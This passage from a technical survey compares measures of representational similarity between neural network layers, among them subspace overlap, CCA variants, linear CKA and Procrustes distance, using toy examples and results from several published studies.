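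The AC/DC overlap and SVCCA can differ sharply for the same layer. Rotating the previous section's toy layer by 45° would reduce the AC/DC overlap at rank 1 to 0.5 but leave SVCCA at 1. Suppose instead that neuron A's responses change from (3, 3, −3, −3) to (3, −3, −3, 3). The strongest direction in neuron space is still neuron A, so the AC/DC overlap at rank 1 is 1. But the neuron now separates the inputs into different groups, and its new response pattern is perpendicular to the old one.

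## Matching layers across networks, and what equal weighting loses

Two networks with the same architecture and training data usually reach similar accuracy even if they start from different random weights. In 2018 it was unclear whether their hidden layers also end up alike. The subspace measures of the time suggested that they do not. This turned out to be largely because those measures count weak directions as heavily as strong ones.

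### Subspace match

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, asked how many neurons in a layer have a counterpart in the same layer of another network. The counterpart may be a combination of several neurons. They take a set of neurons from each layer and call the pair of sets a match if every neuron's response pattern z in one set lies close to the span of the other set:

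distance from z to the span ≤ ε‖z‖.

The distance divided by ‖z‖ is the sine of the angle between the neuron and the span, so ε = 0.5 allows an angle of up to 30°.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one. The algorithm that finds it starts with all the neurons in both layers. It deletes every neuron in the first layer that is too far from the span of the second, then every neuron in the second that is too far from the span of what remains of the first, and repeats both steps until neither deletes a neuron. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

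The experiments used VGG and ResNet convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shared input and the low dimension of early layers. Layers near the output often scored higher too, but some agreement there is unavoidable because two accurate networks must produce similar outputs. Even in these layers, very few small groups of neurons matched each other.

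Wang and colleagues end by asking whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace match is a poor measure. The measure is somewhat suspect because it makes a yes-or-no decision about each neuron, even though a neuron can lie partly in the other layer's span. Suppose 64% of every neuron's squared length lies in that span. Each neuron's distance to the span is then 0.6 of its length. At ε = 0.5 the algorithm deletes every neuron and the score is 0, while at ε = 0.7 it keeps them all and the score is 1.

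*Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) objects that two networks can have identical outputs and no match at all in a hidden layer. The paper's example doesn't show this, because with the weights given, the two networks have different outputs, and one hidden neuron in the first network exactly matches one in the second.

The claim is still correct, as a different example shows. Suppose one network's two hidden neurons respond to four inputs with (4, 2, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0, 2), and another's respond with (4, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 0). If each network outputs the sum of its neurons, both produce (6, 6, 2, 2). But every neuron's distance from the other network's span is 41% of its length, so the subspace match is zero for any ε below 0.41. The overlap of the centred column subspaces is 0.5 because they share one of their two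 directions.

Johnson also argues that two layers with no match should perhaps count as identical if their subspaces are isomorphic. This criterion is too broad, because any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic. Every pair of 64-dimensional layers would count as identical, including layers from networks trained on unrelated tasks.

### Weighting each match by variance

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues approached the problem by comparing inputs instead of neurons. For a centred activation matrix X, the n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product between the layer's activations for every pair of inputs, which measures how alike the layer's responses to those inputs are. A second layer Y has its own matrix, YYᵀ, of the same size. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

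tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F,

which is also the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y. Linear CKA divides this by the corresponding quantities for each layer compared with itself:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians had used the same formula since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient.

The singular value decomposition shows how CKA relates to principal angles. Let uᵢ be the response patterns of X, as before, and let λᵢ = sᵢ² be their variances (leaving out a constant factor). Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the response patterns and variances of Y. Then XXᵀ = Σλᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σμⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. Since tr(uᵢuᵢᵀwⱼwⱼᵀ) = ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩², the squared cosine of the angle between the two patterns,

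CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

The projector onto the column subspace of X is Σuᵢuᵢᵀ, which is XXᵀ with every variance replaced by 1. So for two k-dimensional layers,

overlap = Σᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / k.

Both formulas contain the same squared cosines. The overlap, which here is the mean squared canonical correlation, weights them equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the two variances before summing. If all directions within each layer had the same variance, the two measures would agree.

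Real layers have very unequal variances, and the measures can then disagree almost completely. Suppose a layer has two directions, with variances 100 and 1. Training replaces the weak direction with a new one, perpendicular to both, that also has variance 1. Half of the directions are unchanged, so the overlap is 0.5. The only nonzero term in the numerator of CKA comes from the strong direction, so

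CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 10,000/10,001 = 0.9999.

Now suppose instead that training keeps both directions but swaps their variances. The subspace is the same as before, so the overlap is 1. But each term in the numerator of CKA now pairs a large variance with a small one:

CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 200/10,001 = 0.02.

In the first case, overlap indicates a large change, although the layer's activations are almost the same as before. In the second, it indicates no change, although the layer now barely separates the inputs it used to separate most strongly. Overlap is also 0.5 whether the layer loses the weak direction or the strong one. Kornblith and colleagues raised this as one of their main objections to canonical correlations.

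CKA favors high-variance directions more than weighting by share of variance would, because it multiplies the variances from the two layers. In the first example, the weak direction has about 1% of the variance but only 0.01% of the weight in CKA. Even a moderately strong direction can dominate. For example, a layer might have one direction of variance 10 and a hundred directions of variance 1. The strongest direction accounts for only 9% of the variance, but if another layer with the same spectrum shares that direction and nothing else, their CKA is 100/200 = 0.5, while their overlap is about 0.01.

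### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for any similarity measure, using two networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer in the first network, the layer at the same depth in the second should have the highest similarity score.

They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and calculated how often each measure picked the right layer. They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, trained to translate English into German. They recorded the transformers' activations at four positions within each sublayer, and the table gives the range across these positions.

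| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression R² | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The convolutional test left out the output layer, so a random choice among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time. Mean squared canonical correlation and projection-weighted CCA therefore did no better than guessing. SVCCA, which drops the weakest directions before comparing the rest, did only slightly better, and changing its cut-off did not help. Linear CKA identified the matching layer almost every time.

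Variance weighting does not fully explain CKA's success at matching layers. Linear HSIC has the same weighted numerator as CKA but no denominator, and it picked the right layer only 22.2% of the time, so the normalization matters too.

In the transformer test, all the measures were well above chance. A random choice among 12 sublayers would be right 8% of the time, and the worst result, for linear regression, was 36.9%. Mean squared canonical correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four positions.

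Layer size probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. The transformer sublayers all have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. In the convolutional network, a layer with 16 filters on a 32 × 32 image produces 16,384 activations per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so such a layer can have an expected overlap of 0.33 with any smaller layer, even an unrelated one, by the chance formula k₂/d. For two unrelated layers of 64 neurons, the expected overlap is about 0.001. An equal-weight score may therefore rank a wide layer above the correct one.

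In the extreme case, a layer has as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs, so its columns span all of Rⁿ. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the neurons gives such a layer the same score whatever its activations are.

One transformer result does come directly from the weighting. Between two of the recorded positions, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by its own learned constant. This leaves the column subspace unchanged, so mean squared canonical correlation matched layers correctly 87.8% of the time both before and after the rescaling. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. After the rescaling, CKA also showed that attention sublayers resemble one another more than they resemble the encoder's feed-forward sublayers. This pattern was consistent across networks, but canonical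 correlations couldn't detect it.

The test is based on the assumption that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. This is reasonable for identical architectures, but it reveals little about how a score relates to what a network does. Kornblith and colleagues did check CKA against behaviour in one experiment. They made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.3%. According to CKA, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and found that its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supports the interpretation that the later layers added little.

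They also used CKA to compare networks whose layers have no obvious pairing. When they made an architecture deeper, the additional layers seemed to fit between the existing ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones.

### What separately trained networks share

The 2018 and 2019 results are compatible if networks share their strongest directions and differ in the rest. Kornblith and colleagues tested this directly by multiplying each response pattern uᵢ from one network by the matrix YYᵀ from another. If the second network uses the pattern in the same way, the result points in the same direction as uᵢ and has a length close to λᵢ. This was true of the patterns with large variances, which spanned far fewer dimensions than the layer had. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions,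 matching the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

If the other 54 directions were completely unrelated, the overlap would be only about 10/64, or 0.16, even if the ten shared directions carried nearly all the variance. Subspace match would do no better, because most neurons mix shared and unshared directions, and a neuron with a large enough unshared part fails the test.

This also fits the finding in *SVCCA* that 25 shared directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-neuron layer. But a strong, shared direction is not necessarily useful for classification. Networks could share it because it reflects an obvious property of the images, such as brightness.

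### Measures between the two extremes

Linear regression offers a compromise. It predicts each neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y, and R² is the share of X's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F = Σᵢ λᵢ‖P_Y uᵢ‖² / Σᵢ λᵢ.

Here Q_Y is an orthonormal basis of Y's column subspace and P_Y is the projector onto that subspace. Each direction of X counts in proportion to its variance, but Y's variances do not affect the result. The table compares the three measures on a layer with variances 100 and 1.

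| Change to the layer | Overlap | Regression R² | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak direction replaced | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Strong direction replaced | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Variances swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

R² separates the loss of a strong direction from the loss of a weak one, but like overlap it misses the swap.

Like projection-weighted CCA, R² can change when the two layers are swapped. In the previous section's pair of toy layers, the second layer predicts 90% of the variance in the first, but the first predicts only 10% of the variance in the second. Linear CKA is 0.11 in both directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that projection-weighted CCA equals R² if both its correlations and the dot products in its weights are squared.

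The same idea works for row subspaces, where it is usually called captured variance. Let C_X = XᵀX/(n − 1) be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations in one condition, such as a checkpoint or a task, and let P_Y be the projector onto the k leading directions in neuron space in another. Then

captured variance = tr(P_Y C_X) / tr(C_X)

is the share of the first condition's variance that lies in the second condition's subspace.

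A low value may simply mean that k is too small, because no k-dimensional subspace can capture more than the first condition's own k leading directions do. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, corrected for this by dividing by that maximum. Their alignment index is

A = tr(P_Y C_X) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ),

where the λs are now the k largest eigenvalues of C_X. If the best ten directions hold 80% of the variance and the other condition's ten directions capture 60%, the captured variance is 0.6 and the alignment index is 0.75.

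Elsayed and colleagues devised the index to test whether neural activity uses the same directions in neuron space while a monkey prepares to move and while it moves. They trained two monkeys to wait for a signal before reaching towards one of eight targets, and recorded 127 neurons in one animal and 98 in the other. Most neurons were active in both stages. The researchers took the ten leading directions from a 300-millisecond window in each stage.

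The alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. It was also lower than the index for random subspaces drawn to match the covariance of the recordings, a stricter baseline than k/d because it accounts for neural activity occupying only part of the space. Four existing models of motor cortex all predicted more alignment than the recordings showed. The network model in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* later reproduced the low alignment.

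The two stages were not independent, however. Elsayed and colleagues found that a linear map could predict activity in the movement subspace from earlier activity in the preparatory subspace. An alignment index or overlap of zero therefore shows that a network uses different directions in two conditions, but not that the computations are unrelated.

The alignment index also depends on k, the rank kept. In the example with swapped variances, the index is 1 at k = 2 but 0.01 at k = 1, because the leading direction of one condition is the weak direction of the other.

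Other measures adjust how strongly variance counts. In *An Automatic System for Unconstrained Video-Based Face Recognition*, Zheng, Ranjan and colleagues (2018) represented each video of a face by a subspace and objected that the usual angle-based score treats every basis direction equally. They weighted directions by the logarithm of their variance, which favours strong directions much less than CKA does. But the relative weights then depend on the units of the activations. With variances of 100 and 1, the weak direction gets a weight of log 1 = 0 and is ignored. If every activation were ten times larger, the variances would be 10,000 and 100, and the weak direction would get half the weight of the strong one.

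Canonical ridge, a regularized form of CCA from the 1970s, gives a smoother transition between the overlap and linear CKA. It replaces each variance λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ), where the researcher chooses κ. Directions with variances far above κ then count almost equally, and those far below it count roughly in proportion to their variance. For two layers of equal dimension, setting κ = 0 gives the overlap, and the score approaches linear CKA as κ grows. With κ = 1, the score in the example is 0.80 whether we replace the weak direction or swap the variances. Kornblith and colleagues, who worked out this connection, advise against the method for exploratory work because there is no natural choice of κ.

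### The case for equal weighting

The main argument for weighting all directions equally is that a direction along which activations vary little can still matter, because a later layer can amplify a weak signal.

In networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, this freedom is exact. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances 100 and 1. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten, then doing the opposite for the second, changes the variances to 1 and 100. The network's output is the same for every input, and the overlap between the old and new layers is 1, but their CKA is 0.02.

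Kornblith and colleagues accept that such a change leaves the network's function intact, but they reply that it can affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance, even in a purely linear model, so the scale of the activations influences what the next layer learns. They also found that separately trained networks develop similar large-variance directions, which there would be no reason to expect if scale were arbitrary in practice.

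Amplifying a weak direction also amplifies any noise along it, so the direction is harder to use than the algebra implies. This matters most when the activations are noisy or come from a small sample. With exact activations and many inputs, a direction holding 1% of the variance can still carry information.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, make a related argument about weights rather than activations. An attention head, which moves information between tokens in a transformer, reads from the residual stream through some weight matrices and writes back through another. To estimate whether one head passes information to a later one, researchers often use the Composition Score, which is the size of the product of the two heads' weight matrices divided by the sizes of the factors. The square of this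 score, like CKA, is a sum of squared cosines weighted by squared singular values.

Yamagiwa and colleagues replace the Composition Score with the projection kernel, Σcos²θᵢ, which is k times the overlap. They tested both scores on GPT2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads, before and after a standard simplification of its weights that leaves the output unchanged. For each score, they listed the 20 strongest links between heads for each of three types. After the simplification, 57 of the 60 links remained on the lists for the projection kernel, compared with 16 for the Composition Score.

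This is good evidence that the Composition Score depends on arbitrary choices in how the weights are written. The projection kernel's stability is partly empirical, because the simplification rescales individual coordinates of the residual stream, which can tilt a subspace.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how well each score picked out 36 heads with known roles, since a stable score isn't necessarily useful. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The projection kernel averaged 0.395, linear CKA applied to the weights 0.356 and the Composition Score 0.265. Linear CKA did better than the projection kernel on one of the three types of link, by 0.409 to 0.289. In two other small language models, the projection kernel had the highest average and linear CKA was far behind. The known roles come mainly from studies of a single task, completing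 a sentence with the right person's name, so other tasks might favour a different score.

The argument is weaker for activations. The singular values of a weight matrix show how much the matrix would stretch inputs that varied equally in all directions, but real activations don't vary that way. The variances of activations come from the inputs the network actually processed. They still depend partly on arbitrary scaling, as the ReLU example shows, but they also reflect how strongly the layer responds.

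For two checkpoints of the same network, the choice of measure depends largely on what happens to the later layers. If they stay fixed, they can't compensate for a change in scale, so a measure that ignores variance may miss a change that alters the output. If they train as well, or if a researcher plans to fit a new readout, equal weighting better describes what information remains available. Computing both measures takes little extra work, and a disagreement between them helps show what changed. High CKA with low overlap suggests changes among the weak directions. If CKA is low but overlap is high, the layer has redistributed variance among directions it already had. CKA can also stay close to 1 when a network loses a weak direction that its output depends on.

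## Testing similarity measures against network behaviour

CKA matched the layers of convolutional networks far better than canonical correlations did, but a measure can match layers well and still fail to detect changes that affect what a network does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested similarity measures against network behaviour. They argued that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and specific enough not to react to other changes. CCA-based scores reacted strongly to apparently harmless differences between networks, while CKA barely reacted when the researchers deleted information that a classifier needed.

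Most of their experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018 whose standard version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They tested projection-weighted CCA, linear CKA and the older Procrustes distance.

### The Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. Centre X and Y, and scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1. Then

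d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖²_F = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections of neuron space, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The formula follows from expanding the square, which leaves 2 − 2tr(XᵀYR), and the best R makes that trace equal to ‖XᵀY‖_*. The distance runs from 0 to 2. The quantity ‖XᵀY‖_* works as a similarity score between 0 and 1, called the Procrustes similarity below.

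CKA uses the same singular values as Procrustes similarity but squares them before adding them, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out, so the largest dominate. If all k directions in each layer have equal variance, the singular values are cos θᵢ/k. Procrustes similarity is then the mean cosine of the principal angles, and CKA is the mean squared cosine, which is the subspace overlap.

When variances are unequal, Procrustes similarity falls between CKA and subspace overlap. For the previous section's layer, with variances 100 and 1, replacing the weak direction gives a Procrustes similarity of 0.99, and replacing the strong one gives 0.01. Swapping the variances gives 0.20, compared with 0.02 for CKA and 1 for overlap.

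### Differences between random starts

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights make highly correlated predictions on ordinary inputs. Ding and colleagues therefore expected a measure with high specificity to give a small distance between corresponding layers of two such networks. They compared every layer of one BERT network with every layer of the same network and of another, and averaged the results over five pairs of networks.

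Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of the two networks were further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single network. Under Procrustes, they were closer together than two layers of a single network only when those layers were four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights mainly affect the weak directions, which layers of the same network tend to share. A hypothetical layer shows how this could produce the result. It has 100 neurons, one for each of 10 strong directions with variance 100 and 90 weak directions with variance 1. The same layer in another network shares only the strong directions with it, while a distant layer in the original network shares all the weak directions but only five strong ones.

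| Compared with | Overlap | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, other network | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Distant layer, same network | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Projection weighting reduces the influence of the weak directions, but not enough to correct the order. Here it weights each direction by its singular value, so the 90 weak directions get 47% of the weight, although they account for only 8% of the variance.

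### Deleting principal components

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the distance that a change of random starting weights would produce.

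In BERT's last layer, the probe began at 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Projection-weighted CCA detected the deletion once about 55% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 75%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA at 97%, when accuracy was 63%. Ding and colleagues summarize this as CKA failing to detect changes outside the top 10 components, although a 97% deletion leaves 23 of the 768.

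The size of each reaction follows from the spectrum. Suppose a layer has p components with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₚ, and only the first m remain. Comparing the reduced layer with the original gives

mean canonical correlation = m/p,

Procrustes similarity = √[(λ₁ + … + λₘ)/(λ₁ + … + λₚ)],

CKA = √[(λ₁² + … + λₘ²)/(λ₁² + … + λₚ²)].

If the i-th of a representation's 768 principal components has variance proportional to 1/i, keeping the top 23 retains 52% of the variance. Between the full and reduced representations, the mean canonical correlation is 0.03 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.72, but CKA is still 0.99.

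The value is m/p only when the divisor is the original number of dimensions. Dividing by the smaller dimension would give 1 no matter how many components the researchers deleted, because the remaining subspace lies inside the original one.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found the same difference between CKA and Procrustes by a different method. It adjusted an artificial dataset to maximize its similarity score with a reference dataset, and tracked which of the reference's principal components the artificial data reproduced. The strongest component appeared first. Weaker components appeared at much lower scores with Procrustes than with CKA, so data with a high CKA score could still lack them.

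### Correlation with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. They collected layers from many networks and took the layer with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. They then computed every other layer's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy. With a good measure, the two quantities should rank the layers similarly.

Some of their tasks used linear probes, either on film reviews or on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Others measured the whole network's accuracy on data unlike its training data. HANS, for instance, contains sentence pairs that networks misclassify if they rely on shared words to decide whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations for BERT networks, averaged over layers for tasks where the researchers tested each layer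 separately. Overlap in the table is the mean squared canonical correlation, taken from the paper's appendix.

| What varied | Task | Overlap | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | QNLI probe | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Layer and starting weights | Film review probe | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Film review probe | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
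| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Procrustes was rarely the best measure but usually came close. CKA did worse than Procrustes when the researchers deleted components, as in the earlier test. Overlap did surprisingly well in the first two rows, given how sensitive CCA is to random starting weights. This is partly because each of those rows uses 12 layers from each of 10 networks, so 108 of the 119 comparisons with the reference are between different networks. A measure that exaggerates the distance between networks therefore increases nearly all of the measured distances, which changes their ranking little.

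The HANS result also suggests that differences between random starts may not be harmless. The 100 networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT with different random seeds. They had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but their accuracy on this part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The CCA-based scores tracked these differences best, even though the researchers computed the scores from activations on ordinary data. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.19 for CKA. Some of the variation that CKA discounts therefore seems to matter for behaviour.

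No measure did well when both pretraining and fine-tuning varied, or on 100 image classifiers trained from different starting weights. For the classifiers, Procrustes and CKA each had an average correlation of 0.06 with accuracy on corrupted images.

### Rescaling that leaves the output unchanged

A change that provably leaves a network's output the same gives a cleaner test of specificity. The ReLU example in the previous section rescaled two neurons and compensated in the next layer's weights. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* does the same throughout a trained network, using neural teleportation. It multiplies each neuron's activation by its own random factor, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and adjusts the surrounding weights to cancel the effect. The procedure also works for networks with batch normalization.

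The experiment applied 50 random teleportations to each of three ImageNet classifiers. It compared the activations of the last hidden layer on 25,000 images before and after each teleportation, where an exact match would score 1.

| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
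| Rank correlation of distances between inputs | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The paper lists the Procrustes similarity as Bures similarity, which is the same quantity. It also reports Procrustes distances of 632 to 1,471. These exceed the 0-to-2 scale of Ding and colleagues because the activations were not first scaled to unit size. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, distinguishes the two versions of the distance. The paper's distances are 23–30% of the largest possible value for these activations.

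Every activation-based measure that returned a usable value showed some drift, although the networks' outputs were the same. The drift was small compared with the differences between architectures, where CKA was 0.36–0.54, and between a trained network and a randomly initialized one, where it was 0.01–0.06. The amount of drift also depends on the range of the random scaling factors, and ordinary training may not rescale neurons this way. Even so, a CKA of 0.9 between two checkpoints does not by itself show that the network's function has changed.

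The main comparison did not include canonical correlations, but full CCA is invariant to teleportation. As long as no factor is zero, the rescaling is invertible, so it preserves the column subspace and every canonical correlation is 1. Projection-weighted CCA also gives 1, because it is a weighted average of these correlations.

Truncation breaks this invariance because the rescaling can change which directions have the most variance. In a check on synthetic activations, SVCCA scored 0.97–0.99 instead of 1. The score probably stayed close to 1 because SVCCA's 99% threshold kept most of the directions. Truncating to a small fixed rank could do much worse, as the toy layer in the first section showed.

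Row subspaces lack this invariance even without truncation, unless they fill all of neuron space. Suppose a layer varies along a single direction v, spread evenly over many neurons. Teleportation multiplies each entry of v by that neuron's factor. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is the average factor divided by the root mean square factor. For factors uniform between 0 and 2, this is 1/√(4/3) = 0.87. The direction rotates by 30° and the row overlap falls to 0.75, even though the network's output does not change.

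### Geometry, readable information and behaviour

Teleportation changes a layer's geometry (the distances and angles between its responses to different inputs) but not which patterns a linear readout can extract, provided the readout's weights can be any size. Deleting weak components may barely change the geometry yet remove a pattern that a readout depends on.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects geometry and readouts mathematically. Suppose we find the best linear readout of a random target pattern z across the inputs from each of two layers. With ordinary least squares, the readouts are the projections P_X z and P_Y z. Their average dot product over random targets is tr(P_X P_Y), which is k times the overlap. If we instead penalise large weights, the readouts become proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz,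 and their average dot product is proportional to the numerator of CKA.

Overlap therefore measures how well readouts agree with no penalty on large weights, while CKA measures their agreement with such a penalty. Reading a weak direction takes large weights, so weak directions contribute little to CKA. In an extreme example of the gap, *Contravariance Theory* constructs pairs of layers in which a linear map predicts one perfectly from the other while their CKA approaches zero.

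Both scores average over all possible targets, but a network's task may depend on only a few. A layer can keep almost all of its average agreement and still lose the pattern that separates positive reviews from negative ones. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized layers guarantees a small average difference between their readouts. However, the average difference between readouts can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the layers is spread over many dimensions.

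Behaviour can change even if the geometry and the readable information stay the same. Suppose two neurons swap their responses to every input, but the next layer keeps its old weights. The column overlap, CKA and Procrustes similarity are all 1, because the same patterns are present with the same strengths. The next layer's output generally changes, though, because it now applies each neuron's weight to the other neuron's response. A row comparison can detect this. In the toy layer with variances in the ratio 36 to 4, the swap moves the leading row direction from one neuron's axis to the other's, and the overlap at k = 1 falls from 1 to 0.

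Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested how similarity relates to behaviour by stitching networks together. They fed one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another, then compared the accuracy with the second network's own. They also measured how well one layer's activations could reconstruct the other's. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, pairs with near-perfect reconstruction almost always kept at least 95% of the original accuracy when stitched. Many pairs with poor reconstruction did too, presumably because they differed in information the task did not need.

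These results show what the later layers can do after a map has translated the activations for them. Without the map, unmodified later layers might produce different output, as the swapped neurons show. Reconstruction was always at least as good with an arbitrary affine map as with a rotation and uniform rescaling, and CKA closely tracked reconstruction quality for the rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.94).

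How much behaviour appears to change also depends on how detailed the task is. When Almudévar and Ortega replaced CIFAR-100's 100 categories with its 20 broader groups, the stitched networks almost always retained a larger share of their accuracy, since confusing a maple with an oak doesn't matter when the task is only to recognize trees.

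## Overlap that arises by chance

Larger models have wider layers and more of them, and both raise similarity scores even between networks that have nothing in common. This affects the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models and image models represent the world more alike as they grow, partly because similarity scores between the two kinds of model rose with the models' capability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recalculated the scores with a correction for both effects. Most of the trend in CKA disappeared, but the models still became more alike in which inputs they represent as close together.

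### Why wide layers look alike

Linear CKA compares two layers using each layer's n × n matrix of dot products between the activation vectors for n inputs. If the layers have random, unrelated activations and far more neurons than inputs, the activation vectors within each layer have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Both matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity, so they resemble each other.

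For two unrelated layers with similar spectra, the expected CKA is roughly

D/(n + D), where D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

D is the effective number of directions over which a layer spreads its variance. It equals the number of neurons if every direction has the same variance, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is 0.50 for D = 1,024 and 0.89 for D = 8,192. Real layers concentrate their variance in a few directions, so their chance scores are usually lower than their width suggests. For example, the chance score is 0.05 for D = 50 with the same number of inputs.

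Width also inflates the scores of layers that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of layers whose CKA on unlimited inputs is known, and prove that the measured score approaches 1 as the layers widen while the number of inputs stays fixed. Two such layers with 8,192 neurons each and a true CKA of 0.25 score about 0.92 on 1,024 inputs.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be larger for deeper models.

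### Null calibration

The correction estimates the chance score from the data. For a single pair of layers it has four steps:

1. Compute the score s on matched inputs, such as images and their own captions.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each image has a random caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the original, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
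4. Replace s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between inputs and leaves each layer's width and spectrum unchanged. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1 after calibration. In the constructed example, τ is about 0.889 and s is about 0.917, so the calibrated score (s − τ)/(1 − τ) is 0.028/0.111 = 0.25, which is the true value.

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the procedure shuffles all layers of one model in the same way, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and records the new maximum. These maxima determine the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deep models, as Gröger and colleagues confirm in simulations with up to 128 layers.

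### What survived

The main experiment used 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each measure, Gröger and colleagues correlated the best score across layers with the language model's capability.

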